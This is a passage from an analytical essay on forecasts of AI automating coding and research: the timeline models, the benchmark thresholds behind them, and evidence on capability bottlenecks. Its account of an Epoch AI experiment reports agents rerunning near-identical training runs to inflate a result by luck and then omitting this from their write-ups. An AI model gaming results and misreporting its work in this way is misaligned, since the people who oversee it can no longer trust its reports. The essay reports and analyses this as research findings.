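GATE avoids the issue by converting research spending directly into better software. In the default settings, doubling spending speeds up software progress by only about 10%, which could represent a shortage of compute, good ideas or both. In his review of the paper, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that the model doesn't track how much compute goes to experiments, although he thinks experiments use more than either training or useful deployment. He also thought the model in effect ignores AI that is faster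 or better than people at research, which would make its dates too late.

### How the dates have moved

The AI Futures Project reports that Davidson's model gave about 2040 with the settings he chose. That roughly matches his own results, which were a best-guess date of 2044, or about five years earlier if AI can make up for less training by thinking longer. By December 2025, compute and algorithms had improved faster than he expected, and updated inputs gave medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE's median settings gave 2034, although Epoch AI says the model's outputs depend on its assumptions and are not Epoch AI's forecasts.

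The new data concern the speed of progress, not the distance to full automation. Davidson's requirement of 10³⁶ operations is about 11.5 orders of magnitude above the training run he cites, which used 3 × 10²⁴. Closing this gap takes 23 years at half an order of magnitude a year and 11.5 years at one order of magnitude a year. Doubling the speed therefore brings the date forward by more than a decade, even if the estimated requirement stays the same.

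Data on the share of tasks that AI can already do would help test these models, but the modellers disagree on the figure. In 2023, Davidson put it below 1%, judging by AI's market value. GATE starts at 10% in 2025, partly because of the share of world output spent on computing. Jones and Tonetti put the share of tasks done by machines at 81% in 2023, because they include older machines such as combine harvesters. A figure of 50% would therefore mean something different in each model.

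## Forecasts that set a threshold on a measured trend

Forecasters can choose something measurable, such as a test score or a time horizon, and decide what value would amount to the milestone, rather than estimate the share of tasks that AI can do. The AI Futures Project has done this repeatedly since April 2025, changing both its thresholds and its methods. Its main forecasts are about AI that replaces an AI company's programmers or researchers, which is a narrower milestone than general AI.

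### RE-Bench and the gaps after it

In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, explained how they modelled the arrival date of the first milestone, a "superhuman coder". A company could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many of these AIs as it has research engineers, and each would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The definition did not include deciding which experiments to run.

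The method Lifland trusted more began with RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering. The forecasters used five of its seven tasks. The median person scored 0.12 after two hours of work and 0.66 after eight, and the best AI at the time scored about 0.6. Lifland and Jurkovic counted the test as saturated at a score of 1.5, roughly the average they thought the best human could reach.

To estimate the date, they fitted a logistic curve to the record scores. The scores could not determine the curve's ceiling, so they assumed a bell curve of possible values with a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.25. This put saturation sometime in 2026, and they reported that moving the ceiling by 0.25 changed the date by only about half a year.

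The date is that stable only because the assumed ceilings are mostly well above 1.5. In the formula for a logistic crossing date, the wait after the midpoint is proportional to ln(θ/(L − θ)), where θ is the threshold and L is the ceiling. With a threshold of 1.5, the logarithm is 0.7 for a ceiling of 2.25, 1.1 for 2.0, 1.8 for 1.75 and 2.7 for 1.6. If the ceiling is 1.5 or lower, the score never reaches the threshold. Under the assumed bell curve, the chance of this is only 2%. But the RE-Bench paper's estimates of the highest achievable scores average 1.67 over the seven tasks, and centring the bell curve on 1.67 would raise the chance to about 25%.

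Both forecasters set wider ranges by judgment, which reduced the fitted curve's influence on their forecasts. Lifland's 80% interval for saturation ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's ran from August 2025 to November 2026.

They then added the time needed to get from a saturated test to a superhuman coder. Each milestone includes all the earlier ones, so the gaps follow one another. The table gives median estimates in months, at the 2024 pace of AI progress. The last column gives estimates from FutureSearch, a forecasting company.

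| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks (about a month of human work) | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without tests or clear instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
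| **Sum of the medians** | **42.5** | **32.6** | **74.6** |

Adding the gaps gives a later date than the weakest-component rule would. If AI closed all of Lifland's gaps at the same time, only the longest would count, and the total would fall from about 43 months to 18. In the simulations, help from AI shortened the wait, giving medians of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch.

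FutureSearch roughly accepted the saturation step, so its later date comes mostly from the gaps. In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, Schwarz says the biggest disagreement is over work without outside feedback. Developers train AI with human ratings or automatic checks. If a software project takes people six months, Schwarz finds it hard to imagine researchers producing the training data, or checking the results, in much less time.

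The list of gaps may also be incomplete. A critic quoted in *Comments on AI 2027* argues that people are bad at guessing which abilities a job requires, so they discover new gaps once AI has crossed the old ones. *Comments on AI 2027* replies that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from what superhuman coding needs, but concedes that people once made this mistake about chess. The row for "anything else" allows for such surprises. Nobody can measure in advance how large that allowance should be, and FutureSearch's is nearly five times Jurkovic's.

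### A curve that makes the threshold almost irrelevant

Lifland and Jurkovic's other method extended the trend in METR's time horizons. It started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland's median estimate of the threshold horizon was ten years of human work, while Jurkovic's was a month and a half.

Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, that growth would be superexponential, which they modeled as each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. The next table shows the wait from March 2025 under each kind of growth, before any adjustment for cost or for AI's help with research. The 1,200-year figure is the top of Lifland's 80% interval.

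| Required horizon | Exponential growth | Each doubling 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1,200 years | 104 months | 41 months |

With exponential growth, the forecasters' two thresholds are reached 28 months apart. With superexponential growth, they are reached only eight months apart, because each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doubling times of 4.5, 4.05, 3.65 months and so on add up to 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite by December 2028 and the curve has crossed every finite threshold. The forecast date therefore depends little on the required horizon, but it does depend on the assumed 10% reduction.

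The pseudonymous critic titotal objected that the forecasters gave this curve too much weight. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* concedes that the original argument was underdeveloped, but concludes that the weight should have been higher. One reason is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, and reaching one with finite effective compute requires superexponential growth. The other is that long tasks have more skills in common than short ones. An AI that can manage a 1,000-year project probably needs to learn little more to manage a 2,000-year one.

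The first argument depends on how one defines the horizon. Lifland and Jurkovic had noted in a footnote that METR measures how often an AI succeeds, not whether it succeeds more often than people. If the success rate keeps falling as tasks get longer, even an AI that always beats people has a finite horizon. And if the horizon eventually becomes infinite, we can't infer from that alone whether growth speeds up at a horizon of one day or one century.

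Titotal also found a bug in how the model calculated AI's contribution to research. Fixing it delayed the median forecast by nine months. Lifland's median from the time-horizon method moved from August 2027 to November 2029, almost entirely because of corrections to the model, including those prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson. The estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

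### Coding first, then research taste

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 replaced both methods. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, reached when a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its coding AI. The forecaster chooses the time horizon an Automated Coder needs, and the model converts it into effective compute. It then simulates how fast effective compute grows as companies add chips and staff and AI takes over some of the research.

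Suppose, for illustration, that effective compute has to triple for each doubling of the horizon. Going from one hour to 2,000 hours takes 11 doublings, which requires about 5.2 orders of magnitude more effective compute. At one order of magnitude a year, that takes 5.2 years. If AI assistance doubled that pace, it would take 2.6 years. If instead each doubling of the horizon needed 10% fewer orders of magnitude than the last, the total requirement would fall to about 3.3 orders of magnitude.

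The shape of growth still has a large effect on the forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's developers, preferred superexponential growth. According to the AI Futures Project, switching to exponential growth with his other settings unchanged delayed the forecast date for the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. Using the faster doubling time of recent models, about four months, moved the date under exponential growth back to 2030.

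In the model, the share of coding tasks that AI can automate follows a logistic curve in effective compute, with a ceiling above 100%. If the ceiling were exactly 100%, people would always remain better at some important task, which the developers think is unrealistic. Like GATE, the model therefore can't represent AI failing to automate the last few tasks.

Once coding is automated, research taste becomes the limiting component, because the compute available for experiments restricts what more code can add. The next milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, is an AI whose taste matches that of the best human researcher. Lifland's median estimate was that a top researcher gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as a median one.

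Better taste can speed up the search for still better taste, but perhaps not enough to make each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed quicker than the last. In the model's median case, if only taste improved, each doubling would take 20% longer than the one before, so if the first took six months, the fifth would take about a year. In the group's April 2025 model, each doubling took about 30% less time than the one before, so an endless series of doublings that began with a six-month one would take 20 months in total. In the newer model, doublings get faster in only 38% of simulations.

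With Lifland's median settings and superexponential growth, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the old model to December 2031 in the new one. The AI Futures Project attributes about two of the five years to a smaller contribution from AI before the milestone. About one year came from including compute for experiments, one from slower projected growth in compute and staff, and one from other estimates. Only about 0.6 years came from a measurement, the slower-than-expected growth of horizons at 80% success.

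### Moving the line and moving the trend

The group revised its forecasts again in April and August 2026. The table gives Kokotajlo's threshold and doubling time, with both men's median dates for the Automated Coder.

| Forecast | Threshold (Kokotajlo) | Doubling time (Kokotajlo) | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Three-year horizon | 5.5 months | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
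| April 2026 | One-year horizon | 4 months | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Mainly a 20-fold coding speed-up | 5 months, for the speed-up | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives separate reasons for the two changes in April. It says the doubling time fell because newer models had kept to the fast trend, and because the forecasters had reanalysed older results and switched to the revised task set in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Part of the faster trend therefore reflects the change in task set rather than progress in AI.

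Kokotajlo cut the required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If a model is more useful than he expected from its horizon, the milestone may well need a shorter horizon than he had thought. But Opus 4.6 was also one of the new models behind the revised trend, so its performance brought his date forward by changing both the trend and the threshold.

A simplified calculation separates the two effects. Take Opus 4.5's 27-minute horizon at 80% success as the starting point, and assume plain exponential growth.

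| Required horizon | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Three years (6,000 hours) | 75 months | 55 months |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 67 months | 48 months |

Shortening the doubling time alone makes the forecast about 21 months earlier, and lowering the threshold alone makes it nine months earlier. Kokotajlo's actual median moved by about a year and a half, since his model doesn't assume plain exponential growth. Lifland's forecast also suggests that the doubling time has the larger effect. The update lists no change to his required horizon, only a shorter doubling time of 4.5 months, yet his median moved at least as far as Kokotajlo's.

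### From 27 hours to a year

The same thresholds can be applied to the latest measurements. In November 2026, METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. A one-year task is 2,000 hours of work, which is 74 times as long and therefore 6.2 doublings away:

3.6 × log₂(2,000 / 27) ≈ 22 months

A three-year task is 7.8 doublings away, or about 28 months. Counting from November 2026, the two dates are September 2028 and March 2029.

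These dates are only illustrative, because the 27 hours is a horizon at 50% success, whereas Kokotajlo's thresholds are for 80%. In METR's early data, 80% horizons were between a sixth and a quarter as long as 50% horizons. If the ratio is now one-fifth, the starting point is 5.4 hours, and each date is more than eight months later, at about 31 and 36 months away.

The AI Futures Project also counts a success only if the AI is about as fast as a person and uses no more than its share of computing power, which METR doesn't require. The 27-hour figure comes from public models, while the milestone concerns the models a company has internally. A constant doubling time also leaves out any slowdown and any further acceleration from AI research.

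### Replacing the horizon

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear which time horizon corresponds to the Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. For instance, an AI might handle year-long tasks with clear instructions and automatic tests and still be unable to replace programmers whose work has neither. They kept the time horizon as one way to set the required effective compute and added two others, coding speed-up and revenue.

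They prefer the speed-up, which is how many times faster programmers at AI companies work because of AI. A value of 1 means no help at all, so they extrapolate the speed-up minus 1. If that quantity doubles every d months, the wait from a speed-up of u today to the required speed-up U is

t = d · log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians were 2 for today, 20 for the Automated Coder and five months for the doubling time. The amount above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

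| Changed input | Wait |
|---|---|
| None | 21 months |
| Required speed-up of 32 | 25 months |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 months |
| Speed-up today of 1.2 | 33 months |
| Speed-up today of 4 | 13 months |

All these alternatives come from the update. The full AI Futures Model gives a median speed-up of 32 at the milestone, and surveys of Anthropic's staff imply a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Estimates of today's speed-up vary most. A METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thinks this is too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported 4, which is probably too high.

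The new threshold is easier to interpret than a time horizon, and changing it has less effect on the date. But the starting point is less certain, because the speed-up depends on what people would have achieved without AI, whereas METR can at least rerun its tasks.

The forecasters fitted an exponential curve to the leading company's revenue against the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, annual revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index so far. They guessed what revenue a company would have when it had just built an Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to measure, but it is less closely linked to coding ability than the other two measures are, because it also depends on how much computing power a company devotes to customers and how much profit it makes on each sale.

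All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. I think this agreement is weak support, because the same people chose the thresholds, so the methods may not be independent.

The forecasters acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views, and Lifland looked at the simple speed-up model's results before setting his inputs.

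The question also changed in August. The forecasters now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown, which only some of them had assumed before, so the later medians are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones. The forecasters still disagreed widely. Kokotajlo's 80% interval for the Automated Coder ended in April 2030, and Lifland's ended in October 2070.

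### Grading the scenario

Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, checked its dated predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). In February, they estimated that real progress was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. With more data, they raised the estimate to about 75% in July, and their August update gave a range of 70% to 90%.

The scenario's accuracy varied widely between measures. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, it predicted that scores would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, ahead of the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted.

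The overall grade is a composite index that depends on how the predictions are aggregated. Averaging by category gave between 58% and 66%. Treating every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, though Lifland and Kokotajlo consider that a worse indicator. The result for time horizons also depends on the comparison curve. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical simulation that matched the scenario's dates, but at 0.66 times the pace of the group's original published curve, which contained an error.

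The grade can also be used to project a date. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario places in 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in compute and staff moves this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. At 75% of the scenario's pace, without that allowance, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. This method needs no explicit threshold because it adopts the scenario's assumption about how much progress the milestone requires.

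### The move to 2027

The largest change in the data came in the autumn, when METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted these estimates into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model.

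All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo previously gave even odds of this before 2029, and Lifland's median was about 2030. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

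The main cause of this revision was the new estimate of how fast research was already moving. An easier threshold can't explain it, because the Superhuman AI Researcher needs research taste as well as coding ability. That makes it a harder milestone than the Automated Coder, which Lifland had expected in 2030 as recently as August.

Several methods give dates in 2027 or soon after:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
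|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in research taste at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in staff's reported productivity gains | Mid-2028 |

The earliest date deserves the most caution because it comes from the few simulations that matched the new estimate, a result that was very unlikely under the model. Those simulations may match for the wrong reasons. In the typical one, AI's research taste had already reached the level of a median human researcher by September 2026. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong with the model but reached no firm conclusion. The date becomes later if the simulations must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May.

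The estimate of Anthropic's pace depends partly on which models are counted. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and no lasting change in pace. Including Anthropic's unreleased models makes that explanation much less plausible and gives an acceleration of about 1.9 times. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks.

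Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people now treat that date as the baseline. Naam goes further and extends his criticism of METR's trend to the group's forecasts. His evidence comes from OpenAI and Google, because Anthropic has not published equally detailed data. The November revision, however, relies mostly on Anthropic. The two sides therefore draw opposite conclusions from different companies. One side also measures the length of task that AI completes reliably, while the other measures the speed of research as a whole.

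## Do limiting components hold back real systems?

Part of the dispute over 2027 is whether the things AI still does badly will slow down everything else. Every bottleneck model includes an assumption about this. That assumption can now be checked against real systems, because since 2025 AI has improved greatly on some weak points and much less on others.

### The claim that only memory needs a breakthrough

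Khoja and Hiscott (2025) made the most explicit claim, in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*. Khoja helped develop the ten-ability index on which GPT-5 scored 57%. He and Hiscott examined the abilities on which GPT-5 lost many points and asked whether improving each would take ordinary research and engineering, a breakthrough like the first reasoning models, or a paradigm shift like the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

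| Ability | Evidence in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Visual reasoning | GPT-4o 43.8%, GPT-5 70.8% and people 88.9% on part of a spatial reasoning test |
| Intuitive physics | Best models barely above chance at judging whether a video is physically plausible |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Close to human level in text, weaker when the puzzles are images |
| Hearing and speech | A start-up's voice models far ahead of those from the largest companies |
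| Speed | Faster than people with text, slower at some visual, audio and computer tasks |
| Working memory | GPT-4o 38.8% and GPT-5 59.7% on a test of spatial memory, still below people |
| Memory retrieval | GPT-5 made up answers to over 30% of very specific factual questions, Claude models to far fewer |
| Long-term memory storage | Zero for both GPT-4 and GPT-5 |

They concluded that ordinary research would probably be enough for every row except the last, which would need a breakthrough but probably not a paradigm shift.

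The support for this varies from row to row. The spatial reasoning score rose 27 points in the 15 months between GPT-4o and GPT-5, and at that pace it would have reached the average human score in another ten months. The physics test had no trend to extrapolate. Khoja and Hiscott expected general progress to raise that score anyway, which assumes that abilities improve together.

Only Khoja gave odds, estimating a 50% chance that a company will have publicly released a model with an AGI score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Such a high threshold makes the index work almost like a gate, because even a model with full marks on everything else needs more than 5 of the 10 points for storage.

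The date therefore depends on when the breakthrough comes. METR's time-horizon data shows one breakthrough in just under seven years. At that average rate, the chance of another would be about 37% by the end of 2028 and 53% by the end of 2030, and it would also have to be a breakthrough in memory. Khoja's odds are much higher. He points out that the leading companies are now working on the problem, and quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, saying that many ideas close to existing ones could perhaps solve it. That is a fair reason to give higher odds than a historical rate based on one event, though it's hard to say how much higher.

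### Memory since October 2025

In 2026, AI still seemed to learn poorly from its own experience. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether AI gets better at a difficult task by attempting it. Early results suggested that it struggles to. In October, Naam's *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?* still listed unreliable learning from ongoing experience among the weaknesses of the most powerful models.

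A later example is harder to interpret. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes a report by Andon Labs, which tests how well AI runs a simulated vending-machine business. Claude Fable 5.2 did poorly and had trouble with memory, but memory may not have been the main cause of its poor performance. The model also treated supplier failures and customer complaints as possible traps, took fewer financial risks and paid 40% more for its stock.

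None of these results converts into points on the AGI index.

Meanwhile, developers let models write things down. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a test of simulated robots by Artificial Analysis in which each model had five practice runs at a task and could save instructions for later. Whether this counts as memory is debatable. Hendrycks and colleagues include retaining a procedure and carrying it out when cued among their storage skills, and a model that rereads its own instructions can do something close to that. However, they want to measure the underlying ability, not a strategy that compensates for its absence.

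### How fast the ARC-AGI tests fell

Abstract puzzles looked like another serious weakness in 2025. In May, Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on the coloured-grid test of that name. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test. The top score in the foundation's competition rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

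Khoja and Hiscott had expected ordinary research to solve this. They suspected that models struggled to see the grids rather than to work out the rules, because an engineer had found that enlarging a puzzle without changing its logic greatly lowered the models' scores. The new scores fit that expectation, although we can't tell from them whether perception or reasoning improved more.

Scores rose even faster on ARC-AGI-3, in which agents explore unfamiliar games. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve every game and the best models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

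The setups differ largely in what a model can remember. The standard setup lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of setups using GPT-5.6 Sol. The official setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and eventually deleted its older actions. When the model could instead keep its reasoning and condense old material, its score nearly tripled and it produced a sixth as much text.

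The last column shows how much of each model's shortfall from 100% disappeared.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup | Share of shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 38.3% | 29% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | Over 99% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% | 89% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.6 Sol evidently had other weaknesses that better memory could not fix. The limits of the standard setup accounted for nearly all of the later models' errors.

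Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far in crediting the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. A better harness took the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only to 38.3%, a gain of 25 points. Moving from Sol to GPT-6 Astra under the standard setup adds 49 points. Making both changes adds 87, more than the 74-point sum of the separate gains. Better memory apparently helped the more capable model more, as it would if the two abilities depended on each other.

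The comparison is rough because Sol's scores come from the public games, while GPT-6 Astra's standard score comes from a partly hidden set. An adapted harness may also change things other than memory.

The adapted setups work around the weakness without removing it. A model that keeps its reasoning during a game still will not remember the game a week later. But the best score on the standard setup also rose from under 1% to 79% in eight months, so the models must have become much better at the games themselves.

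A forecaster who treated ARC-AGI-3 as the limiting component in March, when scores were near zero, would have seen most of the gap close before the end of the year. A very low benchmark score is therefore poor evidence of a lasting bottleneck.

These systems still have limits. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee, including the two models with the highest scores on its capability index.

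### Do abilities rise together?

If abilities usually improved together, a weak one would tend to catch up without special attention. The Epoch Capabilities Index gives some evidence that abilities do improve together, since its single number for each model fits most benchmark scores fairly well.

Scores on two abilities can be strongly correlated even when one ability is a severe bottleneck, because correlation measures whether the scores rise and fall together, not how far each is from its threshold. Suppose five successive models score 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 on reasoning and 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 on memory. The scores are perfectly correlated, but if both trends continue, reasoning will reach 90 after three more models and memory after 84.

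Correlations also miss any component on which all models score the same, because a constant score can't correlate with anything. GPT-4 and GPT-5, for example, both scored zero on memory storage. If every model in a correlational study lacked an ability, the study would not detect the effect of that lack, however much it limited overall performance.

A third difficulty is that nearly all scores rise over time. Two abilities with no influence on each other will look closely related if companies improve both every year. Comparing models released at about the same time would be more informative, and recent models are uneven across tests. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Epoch index with 173.4, yet GPT-6.2 Astra beats it by 13.5 points in the simulated robot test. Fable 5.2 scored 16 points higher than Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of scientific computing tasks but almost six points lower on a programming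 test.

The robot test also shows large differences between skills that a person would use in the same job. All nine models earned full marks for steering around packages in a warehouse, but none put any laundry into the washing machine, because they could hardly grasp anything. When they managed to put a box on a shelf, they pressed it between the robot's palms without closing its fingers. They had no such substitute for grasping laundry, so poor grasping limited the laundry task much more than the box task.

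### Two attempts to automate research

The best evidence for lasting bottlenecks comes from AI research, where agents have become strong programmers but often seem to lack judgment.

Epoch AI tested this with InnovationEval, which Owen and Bye (2026) describe in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*. The agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had to invent a way of improving a model after its initial training. Epoch AI compared their work with a recent method by human researchers, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the paper on that method. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time, no internet access and a strong existing method to beat.

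On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But its technique made training much slower, and at equal training time it achieved only 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved almost none of the gain, 2% by Epoch AI's scoring.

Both models also reran nearly identical training runs so that a useless method would look better by luck, and they mostly left this out of their write-ups. A company using such agents would have to check every result, so the researchers doing the checking could become the limiting component even if the agents produced ideas much faster.

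The test became more informative when newer models came out that had already learned the human method from their training data. They didn't need to invent anything, but they still failed to match it. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly rebuilding the method. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and abandoned the attempt after several bad results. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, and it still fell short. A shortage of ideas therefore can't have been the only obstacle.

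For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the research questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas of language models, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage and separate credits for experiments to write a paper on each question. Researchers who had written the original papers graded the results on the conference's scale of 1 to 6. They gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

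The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses resembled those of the human researchers, but the agents abandoned these after weak tests on small datasets. The agent studying personas also stopped exploring after five of its planned 42 hours.

A shortage of time, money or criticism probably does not explain the agents' failure. Both agents left more than half of their usage budget unspent, and a 24-hour extension changed little. AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software had nearly all the same problems.

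Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. But both papers exceeded the page limit, and the conference would have rejected them without review, so the verdict probably didn't depend on the graders' tastes.

The study also recorded what 12 collaborators expected beforehand. Of the 11 who answered a question about how the agents would fail, nine expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The agents overcame all but one of the technical obstacles. Specialists can misjudge the weak point of a system they are about to test, so forecasts of bottlenecks several years ahead deserve some doubt.

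### What the companies' own records show

OpenAI's agents are similarly uneven in everyday research. According to the company's internal data, they succeed without help on 79% of tasks that involve monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involve launching one, and 25% of those that involve writing code to run finished models. If a project needs one task of each kind and the outcomes are independent, an agent would complete the whole project 7% of the time. Perfect monitoring would raise that only to 9%, while raising the weakest skill to 79% would bring it to 22%.

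In practice, people step in when an agent fails, so a weak skill delays the project but doesn't make it fail. That may be why researchers value the agents highly despite their gaps. In an internal survey, 27 of 28 respondents said they would rather work with the newest model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The agents' success rates are hard to compare over time because researchers change which tasks they delegate.

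According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The data come from the company's records of its own work, not from an experiment. FutureSearch adds that, according to Google, Gemini 4 Argon has not reached the company's thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research.

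The 88% figure measures how often people are involved, not how much work they do. Suppose every code change used to take ten hours of a person's time. If 88% of changes now take one hour and the rest take none, the same staff can make 11 times as many changes. If those 88% take nine hours each, they can make only 1.3 times as many. Human involvement would be a mild bottleneck in the first case and a severe one in the second, but the published figure would be 88% in both.

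Anthropic uses a different measure, the share of its AI research and development work that Claude leads. This rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, according to Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work*. To make such figures easier to compare, Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far AI automates it. If these ratings were repeated over time, forecasters could see which tasks are falling behind.

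### Is research judgment catching up?

OpenAI researchers who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, later credited people with every core idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea came from a person but began to work well only after the agent suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named, and some complained that agents lack research taste.

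A scientific test described by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggests the same thing. An agent must work out how an unknown material conducts heat, using a few experiments and a simulator that may be wrong without the agent being told. When the simulator leaves out real physics, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 cope reliably at their default settings. The Claude 5.5 models recover only at their highest reasoning settings. Extra thinking makes up for their weaker judgment, which a strict minimum rule would not allow.

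The models in the two research experiments were older, so those results may understate what AI can do now. But invention seems to be improving more slowly than experimental skill. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents without internet access try to reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 did far better than the others. The models differed in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results, but no run produced a fundamentally new method.

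Where results are easy to measure, people may already be the bottleneck. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy spent months adjusting a training setup by hand, then let an agent work on it overnight. The agent found improvements he had missed. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research* reports his advice that researchers should remove themselves from the process in such cases. He doubts that the gains will carry over smoothly to work that is harder to measure.

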